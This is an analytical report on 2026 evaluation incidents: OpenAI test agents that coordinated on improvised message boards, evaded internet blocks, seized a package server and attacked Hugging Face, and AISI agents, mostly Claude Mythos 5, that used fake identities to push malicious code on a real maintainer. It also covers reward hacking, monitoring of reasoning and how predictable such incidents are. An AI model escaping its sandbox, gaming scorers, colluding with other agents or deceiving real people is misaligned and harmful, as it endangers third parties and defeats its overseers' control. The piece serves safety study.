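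*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. For the investigation, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days.

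OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them joined the attack. But over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined it. An agent's chance of taking part therefore depended mostly on whether it had found the board, and testing single agents without a board would not have revealed this.

The number of agents also mattered. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever start a message board, a test with 100 agents would have a 1% chance of producing a board, while a test with 20,000 would have an 86% chance. The other agents would then only need to find it. In the actual test, agents started two boards within about five hours, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

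OpenAI's technical report on the incident, also from August 2026, shows that similar things had happened before. The agents mainly went through an internal server that supplied them with software packages.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | OpenAI's response at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Tried to get around the block on internet access and left notes for one another on the server | None reported |
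| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with information from the notes | An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access |
| 26 June–4 July | Took administrator control of the server and overloaded it | After an alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5–7 July | | Took the server offline, blocked the known routes and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Built new message boards on a fresh copy of the server | Detected suspicious activity on 19 July |

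Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board in early July or understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators believed 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. An overseer could also have decided which runs to watch based on whether any model had solved the task, or removed the impossible tasks.

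It would have been much harder to predict that the agents would attack Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. An overseer who knew that no such check existed would have expected the agents to simply submit the answers. To predict the attack, the overseer would also have had to know that the agents believed the check existed.

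Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then joined it anyway. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so this is only weak evidence that the system would catch the next unexpected action.

### Ten runs out of 122

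The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It gave agents internet access so that they could download tools for a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute did not anticipate that agents would use this access to target real people. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

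The report gives the total number of runs, which makes it more informative than most accounts of this kind. The last two columns of the table are partly calculated from the report's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

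Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs under these conditions. At that rate, 13 runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A small trial on an imitation of the internet might therefore have revealed the behaviour, provided that the agents treated the imitation like the real internet.

The 21% is a rough estimate. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 36%. But they were not fully independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

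AISI also made mistakes in setting up the challenge. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond the task. The prompt cannot fully explain the behavior, since agents sometimes acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

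AISI could not tell at first whether the agents had recognized that they were dealing with real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes a follow-up study that AISI published in October. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead would be harmful. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, the model attacked just as often.

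Mythos 5 sometimes agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. In those cases, an overseer who took its stated opinion as a forecast would have been wrong. The model also wrongly concluded that real people were simulated, but never the reverse. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and Anthropic reports biased reasoning in separate incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models. Overseers can plan for this error by assuming that the model will treat its surroundings as a simulation whenever that suits the task.

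### What incidents can and cannot show

A single report is enough to disprove a claim that an agent will never take a particular action. It can also show which checks failed and who overlooked the warnings. To judge how common the action is, readers also need the number of runs in which the agent did not take it.

An overseer cannot estimate how often an agent does something unexpected from case reports alone, because most sessions without an incident leave no public record. Ten reports of a coding agent deleting a database could mean one deletion in 1,000 sessions if people have run 10,000 sessions, or one in a million if they have run ten million. If users report only a tenth of all deletions, both rates are ten times as high.

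METR's investigation was very detailed, but almost all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied came from agents that had used the message board. The transcripts are good evidence about how agents joined the attack, but they provide little evidence about the many thousands of agents that never found the board. METR also had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it warns that these copies often made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

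People can report only the incidents they notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents might be responsible. AISI discovered its incident because a general security system flagged unusual data transfers, and has since begun to check earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. A developer with good monitoring may therefore report more incidents than one with poor monitoring whose agents behave worse. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. These logs would be most useful if they also recorded the number of ordinary runs.

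Both 2026 incidents also happened under unusual conditions, because the testers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when run with the instructions and software of its commercial products. If that result holds, a break-in rate measured in the original tests would greatly overstate the risk to ordinary users. That rate would still be relevant to the developer's own staff, who run models without these protections.

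The number of cases found in a deliberate search for misbehaviour does not show how often it happens in everyday work. Anthropic (2026), for example, ran simulations with models from six developers to look for serious misconduct, and the researchers chose situations that might provoke it.

### Unpredictable agents or untested incentives

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. On this view, the agents' actions were hard to predict because nobody could have foreseen how these conditions would interact.

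Much of the evidence in OpenAI's report instead supports the view that the agents were seeking rewards in ways their training had encouraged. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program that it was not supposed to see. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward, which was reward hacking, like calculator hacking. OpenAI later found that such cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during the training runs behind the incident. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply in one of these runs. The research model had also trained during the weeks when agents were already using a message board.

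OpenAI found these trends only when it reviewed old records after the attack, so it could not have used them to make a forecast beforehand. They would have supported a prediction that agents given impossible tasks would look for forbidden ways to score, but not a prediction of which company the agents would attack. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack thought the agent was exploring what it could do, not trying to break things. This fits with reward-seeking, but such exploration could have led to many targets.

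AISI says it had not expected behaviour of this extent and severity. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post about the incident report, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no cyber safeguards attacked real targets, and was more surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' access (Willison, 2026). Both can be right, because attacks of some kind may have been likely even though few people would have predicted that an agent would invent a second reviewer to approve its own code. But Willison wrote after the event, when it is much easier to call something predictable.

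AISI did make one prediction, about a different test. It spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a success rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence, so AISI failed to predict something the model does most of the time.

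Short tests can also miss behaviour that takes time to develop. Anthropic reviewed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use inside the company. The long tasks that most concerned Anthropic were hard to test in so little time.

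AISI has responded mainly by limiting what agents can do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. These measures can prevent or stop an attack even if nobody predicted it.

Researchers still disagree about whether newer models are safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement should partly carry over to real work if it came from better training, but it may not if the models behaved better because they noticed they were being tested. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would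 need agent tasks that the models cannot distinguish from real ones.
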